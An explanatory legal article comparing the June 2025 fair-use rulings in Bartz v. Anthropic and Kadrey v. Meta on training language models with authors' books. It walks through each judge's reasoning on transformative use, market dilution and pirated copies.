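# Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta: how two federal judges disagreed on whether AI training is fair use

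## The two cases and the law of fair use

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, book authors sued the developers of large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, for copying their books without permission and training models on them. Both cases went to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a federal trial court, in San Francisco. In *Bartz*, three writers of novels and non-fiction (Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson) sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled two days later in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*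 (2025). Each judge had to decide whether the copying was fair use, a defence in US copyright law that excuses some copying without permission.

Both judges granted summary judgment, a ruling without trial, to the developer on the claim that training infringed the authors' copyright. Commentators have often called the two rulings opposites, which is wrong as a description of the results. The technology blog Techdirt published *Two Judges, Same District, Opposite Conclusions* within days of the rulings, in June 2025. A year later, the summary line of *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (1 July 2026), from the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, still described the two judges as "reaching opposite rulings". But Techdirt's own article calls the second decision a clear win for Meta, and the U.S. Copyright Office's official case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists the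 outcome as "Fair use found".

The judges openly disagreed about market harm. Judge Alsup held that copyright law does not guard against competition from AI-written books, and compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Chhabria called the comparison inapt and gave market harm more weight than any other consideration. Judge Alsup also treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use that training could not excuse, while Judge Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. Judge Chhabria expected authors to win most later cases, given better evidence, whereas Judge Alsup's reasoning leaves them little hope of defeating the training itself unless a model's outputs infringe. "Divergent" is a fair word for the rulings, and the *Kadrey* plaintiffs used it in June 2026 when they asked for permission to appeal, according to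 Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

### What copyright reserves, and why training involves copying

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights for a limited time. Under *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, only the owner may reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it (such as a translation or film version) or distribute copies to the public, or authorise someone else to do so. Other rights cover public performance. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so a person who reads a history of the Johnson presidency and then writes another in different words does not infringe.

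A computer cannot do the equivalent of reading a book without copying it. Judge Alsup described the copies Anthropic made. Engineers selected books from what he called the central library, the company's permanent store of purchased and pirated books, and copied them into a training set. They then made a "cleaned" copy of each book, without headers, footers and page numbers, and converted that into a "tokenized" copy, in which numbers stand for short sequences of characters. The company copied this version repeatedly during training, as the model learned statistical relationships between the sequences. The authors contended that the finished model also contained compressed copies of the books, because it had memorised them almost word for word, and Judge Alsup assumed this was true. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate how many copies it had made of any given work.

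The companies first had to obtain the books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought and scanned millions of print books. Meta downloaded its books from shadow libraries, websites that offer free downloads whether or not the material is under copyright. These downloads included at least 666 copies of books whose copyrights the thirteen authors hold.

Copying on this scale made the first step of the authors' case easy. Meta did not dispute that they had shown, on the face of it, that it infringed their reproduction rights, so the remaining question was whether fair use excused the copying.

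The rulings did not cover two other possible complaints, one about the models' output and one about Meta sharing the books. The *Bartz* authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. In *Kadrey*, neither side's expert could make Llama produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. The *Kadrey* authors also claimed that Meta had uploaded their books to other people while downloading them over a file-sharing network, but neither side asked for judgment on that claim, and Judge Chhabria left it for later.

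### Fair use and its four factors

Fair use is in section 107 of the Copyright Act, which mentions criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. These examples do not settle a case. The U.S. Code's *§ 107. Limitations on exclusive rights* instead directs courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The main inquiry is whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's.
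2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels sit closer to the core of copyright than factual works or computer code do, and unpublished works get more protection than published ones.
3. The amount copied, in relation to the whole work. Taking all of a book counts against the copier unless the purpose reasonably requires it.
4. The effect on the work's potential market or value. Here judges consider what would follow if copying of the same sort became widespread, as well as what this defendant's copying did.

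The list is not exhaustive, and courts have no formula for combining the factors. A commercial use can be fair, and a highly transformative use can still fail because of its effect on sales. Judge Chhabria quoted a 1985 Supreme Court decision that called the fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use", and he built his analysis around that factor. Judge Alsup weighed the factors together without ranking them and found that all but the second favoured Anthropic on training.

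Both judges drew on the same four precedents. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of a Roy Orbison song, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the fair use factors together in light of copyright's purposes, and held that the relevant market harm is substitution for the original, not demand lost to ridicule. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool that showed users only scattered snippets. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of Java code in a new software platform was fair use, and said the doctrine must adapt to changes in technology. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the foundation, which had licensed to a magazine a Warhol portrait based on another artist's photograph. The Court required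 judges to examine each use of a work separately, based on what the copier did with it rather than what the copier intended.

None of these four precedents involved software that can write new books, which is why two judges could apply them and the same four factors, two days apart, and reach incompatible views of what the law protects. Even if only substitution counts, a judge still has to decide whether a machine-written romance novel "substitutes" for a human-written one when it copies none of the sentences. The Supreme Court had no reason to consider that question when it decided *Campbell* in 1994.

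### Who has to prove what

Fair use is a defence, so the party that did the copying bears the burden of proof. Judge Alsup applied this rule strictly. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing which texts went into its training sets and then taken it back, and he held the resulting gaps in the record against the company.

Judge Chhabria accepted the same rule with two refinements. The defendant carries the burden on the defence as a whole, so it need not win every factor. And once a defendant produces evidence that its copying did not harm the market, a plaintiff who offers no empirical evidence in reply will lose the fourth factor. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books after Llama 3 was released. The plaintiffs answered with little more than a passing reference to reports of AI-written books on Amazon. They also failed to raise market dilution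 (sales lost to a flood of competing works), an argument that Meta had no reason to make for them. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Judges Take Divergent Paths to Find AI Training "Fair Use"* (2025), a law firm's note, wrongly attributes that failure to the defendant.

### Summary judgment

A judge may grant summary judgment when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters to the result. The judge must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion. Fair use suits this procedure fairly well because the final question is a legal one for the judge, but a jury must first resolve any genuine dispute about the underlying facts.

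The procedure greatly affects how far each ruling reaches. Only Anthropic had asked for judgment in *Bartz*, so Judge Alsup accepted the authors' version of the facts. He assumed that training would bring an explosion of competing works and that a market in training licences (paid permission to use a work as training data) could develop. Anthropic still won on training because, in his view, the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors against either loss. Stronger evidence of either one would therefore not have changed his answer.

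In *Kadrey* both sides asked for summary judgment, and the result depended on the evidence in the record. Judge Chhabria agreed with his colleague about training licences, but he thought the market dilution argument could win. He said the fourth factor would have gone to a jury if the record had contained any evidence of dilution that a jury could have used. He again tied the result to the record in a follow-up ruling on a related claim, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, calling Meta's copying fair use "based on the evidence presented at summary judgment".

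So thin evidence explains only Judge Chhabria's decision. He thought different economic evidence could have affected the outcome. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* reports that both judges thought this, but Judge Alsup left open a case in which the model's outputs themselves infringe, and no amount of sales data would turn *Bartz* into that case.

Judge Alsup denied Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated copies in its central library. He found that every factor weighed against fair use for those copies, and said there would be a trial on them and the resulting damages.

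### Who the rulings bind

A district court is a trial court, and its judgment binds the parties to the case. Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but they have no duty to follow it, even within the same court. Judge Chhabria quoted Judge Alsup's order in his own but disagreed with it on market harm and on the downloading of pirated books. Decisions of the Supreme Court and of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, bind both judges. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit ruled against an AI developer on 29 September 2026, but that court sits in Philadelphia and its decisions do not bind courts in California.

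Later judges have therefore had to consider the question for themselves. In October 2026 another California federal judge, hearing music publishers' claims over song lyrics, called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. That month the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, urged a New York judge hearing claims against OpenAI to give little weight to the two San Francisco rulings, both of which OpenAI had relied on.

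The number of people a ruling binds depends on whether the judge has certified a class, which allows a few plaintiffs to sue on behalf of many. Judge Chhabria had not certified one when he ruled, because Meta preferred to seek judgment first. This spared Meta the expense of class proceedings, but it meant that a victory would bind only the thirteen named authors. Everyone else whose books Meta used can still sue. Judge Alsup had not certified a class in *Bartz* when he ruled either, but he did so afterwards, and Anthropic settled with the class in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the settlement covers only the company's past liability for pirated works.

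The table sets the two rulings side by side. The rows on the four factors concern copying for training.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (Judge Alsup) | *Kadrey v. Meta* (Judge Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use: "quintessentially transformative" | For fair use: "highly transformative" |
| Nature of the work | Against fair use | Against fair use, but of little weight |
| Amount copied | For fair use: whole books reasonably necessary | For fair use: whole books reasonably necessary |
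| Effect on the market | For fair use: competing works are not a harm that counts | For fair use on this record: dilution counts, but the authors offered no meaningful evidence of it |
| Pirated copies | Keeping them in a central library is a separate use, and not a fair one | Downloading shares the purpose of training, and is fair use on this record |
| Outcome | Summary judgment for Anthropic on training and on scanning purchased books; trial ordered on pirated library copies | Summary judgment for Meta on copying for training; claim over uploading still open |
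| Who is bound | The three authors and two companies they own; a later class settlement covers past claims over pirated works | The thirteen authors |

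## Judge Alsup: training a model is like learning to write

Judge Alsup saw training a language model as much like a person reading books and learning to write. Someone who buys a novel does not pay its author again for rereading it, remembering it or drawing on it years later in a book of their own. He reasoned that Anthropic might owe authors for acquiring their books, but not for using them to teach a model to write, as long as the model's users received nothing that infringed.

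Judge Alsup's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is a strong statement of this view partly because he conceded so many facts to the authors. He accepted that Anthropic chose their books for the quality of the writing, that it could have trained its models on other books or on none, and that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. Anthropic still won on training, so proving one of those facts is not enough to answer him. Authors Alliance, in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), called his analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

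### Separating the uses

Fair use excuses particular uses of a work, so a judge has to decide how many uses there were before weighing any factor. Anthropic argued that there was only one, because it had made every copy in order to train models. Judge Alsup sided with the authors, who argued that there were at least two: the company first built a vast library of potentially useful books, then trained particular models on changing selections from it.

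He relied on *Warhol*, the Supreme Court decision that requires judges to examine each use separately. If a judge defines the use too broadly, one fair purpose can excuse a good deal of infringement. Some copying involves a single use. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), Google made thumbnails of images from other websites and put them straight into its search engine, where they served only as pointers to the originals. Anthropic's conduct looked more like that of the oil company in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1992). Texaco's employees used scientific articles that the company had bought for a central library, kept copies in their own desk libraries, and occasionally used copies in the laboratory. The desk copies infringed, but the laboratory copies were plausibly fair.

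Anthropic's library likewise served purposes other than training. The company drew different subsets of books for different models, kept books that it had decided never to train on, and built tools for searching the collection. Judge Alsup therefore assessed the library copies separately from training, and refused to excuse the pirated ones as fair use. But the separation helped Anthropic on training, because he could consider how the company used a book in training without considering how it had obtained the book.

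### The four training copies

Judge Alsup identified four kinds of copy made during training: the working copy in the training set, the cleaned copy, the tokenized copy, and the compressed copy inside the finished model. To choose books for the training set, engineers browsed the library by language, subject and the author's fame, sometimes opening individual books. They tested selections of different sizes and contents to see which gave the best model. At the cleaning stage, Anthropic could also delete duplicates or drop a whole category of books.

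When Anthropic made the tokenized copy, it also reduced some words to simpler forms ("studying" became "study"). It then trained the software on this copy, using trial and error to map how each word fragment related to the others, both within one book and across trillions of fragments from other books and websites.

The compressed copy is more contentious. Judge Alsup assumed that it existed and that the model could recite the books on request, and he quoted a line from the authors' exhibits about the models memorising "A LOT, like A LOT". This assumption strongly favoured the authors, because a compressed copy becomes part of a commercial product, while the working, cleaned and tokenized copies stay with the developer. He held that a compressed copy was also part of a transformative use if training reasonably required it. Proof that models memorise books would therefore not, by itself, change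 his answer.

### Why he called training transformative

People read books for their stories, facts and prose, whereas Anthropic used them to map the relationships between fragments of text, so that a finished model could take in a new prompt and return new writing. Judge Alsup thought this purpose was plainly different, "spectacularly so". He acknowledged that Anthropic was interested in the authors' art. Its customers wanted Claude to write as accurately and compellingly as the authors did, and the company prized "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Without such books, it would have had to spend more on staff writers to produce good examples, on engineers to improve bad ones, and on electricity for further rounds of training. He considered the use transformative because the models learned from the books in order to write something different, and did not replicate or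 supplant them.

He could say this because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Anthropic had placed additional software between the model and the public to filter both users' prompts and the model's outputs. Judge Alsup compared these filters to Google's limits on the snippets in its book search, which kept people from using the search to read whole books. He relied on the lack of infringing output again under the third and fourth factors.

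The authors made three arguments against calling the use transformative. They first compared training Claude to training any person to read and write, and claimed a right to exclude Anthropic from that use. Judge Alsup turned their comparison against them. He answered that authors can charge readers for getting access to a book in the first place, but cannot stop anyone from learning from it. He called it "unthinkable" to make readers pay each time they recalled a book or drew on it to write in new ways.

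The authors also argued that Anthropic had set out to memorise the creative elements of their books, which copyright protects, as well as the unprotected ones. Judge Alsup treated this as the same argument. He said Claude had produced grammar, composition and style distilled from thousands of works, but had not given the public a particular book's creative elements or any one author's identifiable style. In his view, a person who read all the modern classics, memorised them and then wrote in a blend of their best manner would break no law, because copyright does not extend to methods, concepts or principles, even when a protected work illustrates them. Courts had applied the same limit to stock storytelling elements, "user-friendly" software design and chord progressions.

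This answer works well for Claude's output but less well for the compressed copy. A model that stores a book almost word for word holds more than the principles of good writing, and a human reader's memory is not a copy that the Copyright Act regulates. To excuse the compressed copy, Judge Alsup had to rely on Anthropic's purpose, reasoning that the company needed the copy for something transformative and kept it from the public. That argument is respectable, but it doesn't depend on the likeness between a model and a reader.

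Lastly, the authors argued that the law should not let computers do what it lets people do, and they had a recent ruling to cite in support.

### Why the *Ross* ruling did not help the authors

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained its legal search tool with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that this was not fair use. Sag (2025) notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in the case, had earlier refused to grant summary judgment on the question.

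Judge Alsup distinguished Judge Bibas's ruling because Bibas had twice stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, meaning that it wrote nothing new, and because the tool, like the system whose material it had learned from, found court opinions on a given legal topic. His description is accurate. According to *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, Bibas found that Ross had copied the headnotes to "make it easier to develop a competing legal research tool" and pointed out that only non-generative AI was before him.

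Judge Alsup suggested that a better comparison with Claude would be an AI tool that learned from court opinions, briefs and law review articles and then answered prompts with new legal writing. He cited *White v. West Publishing* (2014) as a case with "facts much like those" in which the court found fair use. The likeness is weaker than he made it sound, because the publishers in *White* had put lawyers' briefs into searchable databases and had not built a tool that wrote briefs.

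The distinction has held up so far. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, affirmed the ruling against Ross for the Third Circuit and noted that Ross's tool only returned existing passages and that the company aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants in pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

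The Bloomberg Law report *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) mentions another difference, that legal summaries involve relatively little creativity. Judge Alsup did not use this difference, which favours the book authors under the second factor. The distinction based on competition is not entirely secure either. Claude is not itself a rival to the authors' books, as Ross's tool was to Westlaw, but Judge Alsup accepted that it could help less capable writers produce books as good as the authors' own in the same categories. He dealt with that problem under the fourth factor.

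### The nature of the books and the amount copied

The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, counted against Anthropic. The company accepted that all the books, including the non-fiction, contained expressive elements, and Judge Alsup accepted that it had chosen them for their expressive qualities. But he saw this factor mainly as an aid to the others, because it helps a judge compare the original work with the new use and decide whether the copier took too much.

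To assess the amount copied, Judge Alsup adopted the Google Books decision's test, which depends less on how much the copier took than on how much the public can get as a competing substitute. The authors had not traced any of Claude's output to their books, so he found the copying "especially reasonable".

Judge Alsup thought the authors had a stronger point when they said that Anthropic did not strictly need their books. Someone who copies a work without needing it must have a particularly compelling justification. He found that justification in the amount of text that training requires. Both sides agreed that a model needs billions of words. A developer training on books alone would need millions of books, and one that mixed a small share of books with other text would still need hundreds of thousands. Under the law, the copying only has to be reasonably necessary. He concluded that since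 it was reasonable to use so many books, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other.

One problem with that reasoning is that the more books a developer copies, the easier it becomes to justify copying each one. It also shows only that Anthropic needed a great many books, not that it needed these books without permission. Judge Chhabria reached the same result on the third factor with a simpler argument. Models work better with more high-quality text, so a whole book does more to train one than half a book would.

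### The schoolchildren comparison and Judge Chhabria's reply

Under the fourth factor, Judge Alsup asked whether Anthropic's copying displaced demand for copies that the authors already sold or readily could sell. He found that the training copies did not, "or not in the way that counts under the Copyright Act". The authors predicted an explosion of competing works, such as other accounts of the same factual events and other compelling fiction. He assumed they were right, but wrote that their complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. He reasoned that the Act exists to advance original works and does not protect authors against competition. He also held that the Act gives them no claim to a market in training licences.

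In his order, Judge Chhabria accused Judge Alsup of "brushing aside" the harm that generative AI can do to the market for the works it learns from, and called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt". Teaching children to write produces more writers, but a trained model lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity otherwise needed.

Judge Chhabria objected to the use of the schoolchildren comparison to dismiss market harm. Press accounts have blurred this point. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* reports that he also found Judge Alsup's remark that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones to be insufficient, but he never quoted that remark. It belongs to the discussion of purpose, where the two judges agreed that training is transformative.

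Judge Chhabria had his own doubts about comparing models with readers, and they worked in Meta's favour. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, so Meta's use shared the book's purpose. He replied that a model learns by predicting a missing word, checking the answer, and repeating this billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. He also said that Meta's copying differed from a professor copying a book for a student, because it went into a tool that anyone can use and could therefore multiply creative expression far more than teaching individuals can. In his analysis, the scale of a model's output makes training more transformative under the first factor, but also potentially more harmful under the fourth.

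Judge Alsup is right that copyright has never let authors object when their readers write rival books. He also considered the scale of the problem, since he assumed an explosion of competing works. Judge Chhabria's point about numbers defeats the comparison only if it matters legally how much non-infringing competition a copier's conduct creates.

Judge Chhabria has good grounds for thinking that scale might matter, because the fourth factor covers the effects of widespread copying. A tool that can turn out millions of books could affect an author's sales far more than a child who grows up to write novels. Another difference, which neither judge dwelt on, is that a child who reads a borrowed book makes no copy of it, so the question of fair use never arises. An AI developer is more like Judge Chhabria's professor, who has to copy the book first.

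Judge Chhabria also had the stronger argument about precedent. Judge Alsup had supported his remark about competition by citing *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a video game company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. When Meta relied on the same case, Judge Chhabria pointed out that the competing games had not benefited from any creative expression in the code. Language models do benefit from the expression in books. Judge Alsup could hardly have disputed this, since he accepted that Anthropic picked the authors' books for their expressive qualities.

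Judge Chhabria lacked evidence for his account of market harm. He acknowledged that it rested largely on his general understanding of generative AI, and that courts cannot decide cases on that basis. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) describes his statement that most training will probably be illegal as dicta, meaning remarks that the result of a case does not depend on. His reply to Judge Alsup was also dicta, since Meta won anyway, whereas Judge Alsup's schoolchildren comparison was part of the reason Anthropic won.

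### What the order leaves open

Judge Alsup's ruling that training is fair use covered only part of the process of making Claude. He did not consider the later steps that refine a trained model, or any copies that went into the filtering software. He also declined to rule on copies that engineers made from the library for purposes other than training. Hundreds of engineers had access to the library, and Anthropic had "dodged discovery" about what they did with it, so the record did not contain enough evidence to rule either way.

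The authors also narrowed the case by telling the court that they were suing over their right to reproduce their books, not their right to prepare derivative works. Judge Alsup did not decide what difference this concession made to the tokenized copies or to the compressed copies inside a model.

By far the largest gap concerns output. Judge Alsup said twice that the authors could bring a different case if Claude ever gave users infringing text, whether exact copies or close imitations. Much of his reasoning would be hard to repeat in that case, because the analogy with Google's snippets would fail, the public would be getting the authors' expression, and people might read Claude's version instead of the book. He did not say how much infringing text would change the result, or whether it would make the training itself unlawful or only make the developer liable for the text.

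Judge Alsup assumed that the models could reproduce the books, so his ruling relies heavily on the software that kept such output from the public. A developer cannot count on a filter like this if people can download its model and run it themselves, as they can with Meta's Llama. Meta instead used further training to stop Llama from reproducing books, and the experts' tests in *Kadrey* suggested that this had worked. Judge Alsup did not have to consider a downloadable model that had memorised its training books and would reproduce them for anyone who asked.

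## Judge Chhabria: training will often be unlawful because of market harm

In Judge Chhabria's view, copyright law is meant above all to preserve people's incentive to create by letting them earn money from their work. Copying that takes away much of that income removes much of the incentive. He therefore thought that nearly every fair use case depends on whether allowing that sort of copying would substantially shrink the market for the original.

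In his 40-page order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Chhabria expected training AI on copyrighted works without permission to be unlawful in most cases because of market harm, so that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". But he ruled against the thirteen authors suing Meta because they had given him almost no evidence of such harm.

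Judge Chhabria ranked the fourth factor, market effect, above the other three because he treated all four as parts of a single inquiry into whether the copier's product is likely to replace the original in the marketplace, and the fourth factor addresses that directly. He based the ranking on the Supreme Court's 1985 remark about the "single most important element", but that authority is open to challenge. *At hearing before Judge Chhabria, Meta appeared one step away from prevailing* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, calls the remark dicta, and the Court later told judges in *Campbell* to weigh the factors together. *Warhol* gives him firmer support, since the Court there called substitution copyright's "bête noire".

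### Why a highly transformative use could still be unfair

Judge Chhabria saw "no serious question" that Meta's use was highly transformative. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, but Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. The authors helped Meta on this point by acknowledging that language models can act as personal tutors and draft business reports. Several also testified that they had used such models to find recipes, get tax or medical advice, or translate documents.

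The authors argued that Llama, unlike a parody or a review, had "no critical bearing" on their books. Chhabria replied that copying can be justified by other purposes than commenting on the original, such as providing a valuable service to the public, especially if the public never gets access to the copy. The authors also argued that Llama could mimic their writing, which made the training a mere "repackaging" of their books. But copyright does not protect style, and the experts' tests had shown that Llama would not reproduce passages of any significant length.

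Chhabria found no sign that Meta had built Llama to write books that would compete with the authors' books. In a footnote, he added that a developer who built a model for that purpose would have a weaker claim that its use was transformative, though probably still some claim, because "transformativeness isn't an on-off switch".

Meta gives Llama away, but it expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. That made its copying commercial, which is harder to justify than non-commercial copying. Judge Chhabria did not think this commercial purpose outweighed such a transformative use under the first factor, but he said it could matter a great deal if the copying also harmed the market for the authors' books.

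Meta suggested that its strong position on the first factor should more or less end the case. Judge Chhabria disagreed, because no rule makes a transformative use automatically fair. He held that the authors now had to "win decisively" on the fourth factor, market harm. They could still prevail, but a weak showing on that factor would defeat them.

Judge Chhabria had few precedents for rejecting a fair use defense when the copying was highly transformative. At the hearing on 1 May 2025, he asked the lawyers whether they could name a case where a court had done so, perhaps because of the fourth factor. ChatGPT Is Eating the World offers *Warner Bros. v. RDR Books*, about a Harry Potter lexicon. The publisher eventually released the lexicon after correcting its excessive copying, so the case offers little guidance on competing works that copy nothing.

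### What a model takes from a book

The second factor, the nature of the works, favoured the authors, whose books were mostly novels, memoirs and plays. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) disputed this, arguing that the company had extracted only unprotected information about how the books used words, and that the books' earlier publication also helped its case. It relied on *Sega* and on *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which Connectix copied the code of Sony's games console to learn how it worked and build a compatible product.

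Judge Chhabria answered that people express their ideas through word choice, word order, grammar and syntax. Even if a model learns only statistics about these, the statistics come from the authors' creative choices. He contrasted this with Google's book search, which would work just as well if the books were full of gibberish, whereas a language model needs good writing to produce it.

Chhabria gave the second factor little weight because it rarely decides a case and counts for less once a work has been published. His point about expression mattered much more under the fourth factor, where he used it to argue that a model competes with authors by using what copyright protects in their books.

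The third factor, the amount copied, favoured Meta. Chhabria doubted that the amount mattered much, since Llama would not output any meaningful part of the books however much of them Meta had copied. He also noted that Meta's reason for copying whole books, which was to train a better model, hurt its case under the fourth factor, because a better model can write stronger competitors to those books.

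### How market dilution works

Judge Chhabria identified three ways training might harm the market for a book. The model might reproduce the book, or something very close to it, so that people read the output instead. The developer's failure to pay might damage a market for training licences. Or the model might produce many books that compete with the original without copying anything from it (market dilution).

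He quickly rejected the first two theories as applied to these authors. Llama could reproduce far less of their books than Google's search tool, which could show up to 16% of a book in snippets. He called the licensing theory circular, since every copier who relies on fair use has declined to pay for the use.

He called the third theory "far more promising". Under this theory, training on copyrighted books makes a model better at writing. People then use the model to produce new books quickly and with little effort, which they sell or give away. Some readers choose these books over the originals, and others never notice the originals among so many competitors. Authors earn less, and fewer people find it worthwhile to write.

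Judge Chhabria expected AI-generated works to hurt some authors more than others. He was confident that lesser-known biographies of Lyndon B. Johnson would lose readers, though Robert Caro's celebrated *Master of the Senate* probably would not. AI-generated novels might reduce sales of the typical romance or spy novel but not of classics such as *The Catcher in the Rye*. He also thought magazine articles were vulnerable, especially if the AI versions were free. He was less sure about memoirs, because people read them out of interest in the author.

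An author's fame matters here because some readers look for particular authors. Chhabria wrote that AI-written books probably wouldn't take many sales from Agatha Christie but could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed or selling enough to keep writing. This is important to his case because a measure of harm based only on today's bestselling authors could miss the newcomers whom copyright is also supposed to encourage.

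Market harm also depends on the kind of work. Someone reading about a current event or how to look after a garden mainly needs clear and accurate information, while a novel's reader may care about its tone, characters, plot and depth, and whether a person wrote it. AI might therefore harm the market for news and gardening books more than the market for novels, although Chhabria insisted that such works deserve no less protection.

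### Why he thought dilution should count

Meta, several law professors supporting it, and the legal scholar Matthew Sag argued that a model's outputs cause legally relevant harm only if they infringe copyright. Judge Chhabria disagreed. *Campbell* limits the fourth factor to harm from substitution, and he reasoned that someone who buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other. He called this indirect substitution, a term he borrowed from Sag.

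Chhabria also explained why dilution had not mattered in earlier cases. Most of them compared one original with one later work. If the later work was somewhat similar but not a copy, it might take a few sales, which the law could allow. The digital tools in *Authors Guild v. Google* and *Perfect 10* could at most show people the originals, whereas a language model can generate millions of new works. He therefore thought the lack of precedent was a poor reason to ignore the problem, especially since the Supreme Court had told judges to consider significant changes in technology.

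The argument also came up at the hearing. According to RNZ (2025), Meta's lawyer Kannon Shanmugam said that copyright owners have no right to protection from competition "in the marketplace of ideas". Judge Chhabria replied that stealing from that marketplace to develop one's own ideas would be copyright infringement. His reply assumes that the copying is unlawful, which is what a fair use case has to decide. The order gives a better answer, that the competitor's product gets some of its quality from the authors' protected expression.

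### The comparison that measures the harm

Judge Chhabria accepted that language models would compete with authors to some extent even if no developer had ever copied a copyrighted book. He said that market harm should therefore be measured against a world in which developers do not train their models on copyrighted books. Measuring it against a world without language models would include harm that would have happened without the copying.

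Suppose a novelist would lose 50 sales a year to a model trained without copyrighted books and 80 to one trained with them. Under Chhabria's test, only the extra 30 lost sales would count as harm from the copying. Evidence that AI-written books are selling well, or even that they are taking sales from a particular author, is therefore not enough. The author also has to show that training on copyrighted books increased the lost sales.

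Judge Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books would usually make a difference to the market harm. The record contained plenty of evidence that books improve a model's creativity and its ability to write at length, and he presumed that a model trained only on books not protected by copyright would perform much worse. But this evidence concerns the model's quality, and neither side had measured how much of any lost sales would result from the difference in quality.

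### How the authors lost

The complaint alleged two kinds of market harm: users could get Llama to reproduce text from the authors' books, and Meta's copying had damaged the market for training licences. The authors did not mention dilution in the complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment.

Meta pointed out that the authors had no evidence of lost book sales. In a study for Meta, the economist Michael Sinkinson found no discernible effect on sales of their books, or of other books in Llama's training data, shortly after the release of Llama 3 in April 2024.

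The plaintiffs' lawyers attacked this study in April 2025. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (Pritt, Boies and colleagues, 2025) said that Sinkinson had looked at sales rankings on a single website, not at actual sales, and had covered only eight weeks. It also said he had admitted that this period was too short to observe Llama 3's full effect. If this description is correct, the study was weak evidence about the long-term effects that worried Judge Chhabria. But the plaintiffs had no sales study of their own.

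Pritt and colleagues could have used the same brief to make the case for dilution, but they spent most of their roughly ten pages on the fourth factor discussing licences and the book purchases Meta had avoided by downloading pirated copies. They discussed dilution only in a footnote and part of a paragraph, both of which cited a report by their economist, Daniel Spulber, that mentioned often low-quality "AI-generated copycat books" flooding Amazon. They opened the paragraph by calling Meta's focus on whether Llama's users create competing works "misplaced", dismissing the subject that Judge Chhabria would consider most important.

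Meta replied three days after that brief was filed. Its lawyers said Spulber had admitted under oath that he knew of no one who had used a Meta model to generate a book, let alone one that competed with the authors' books.

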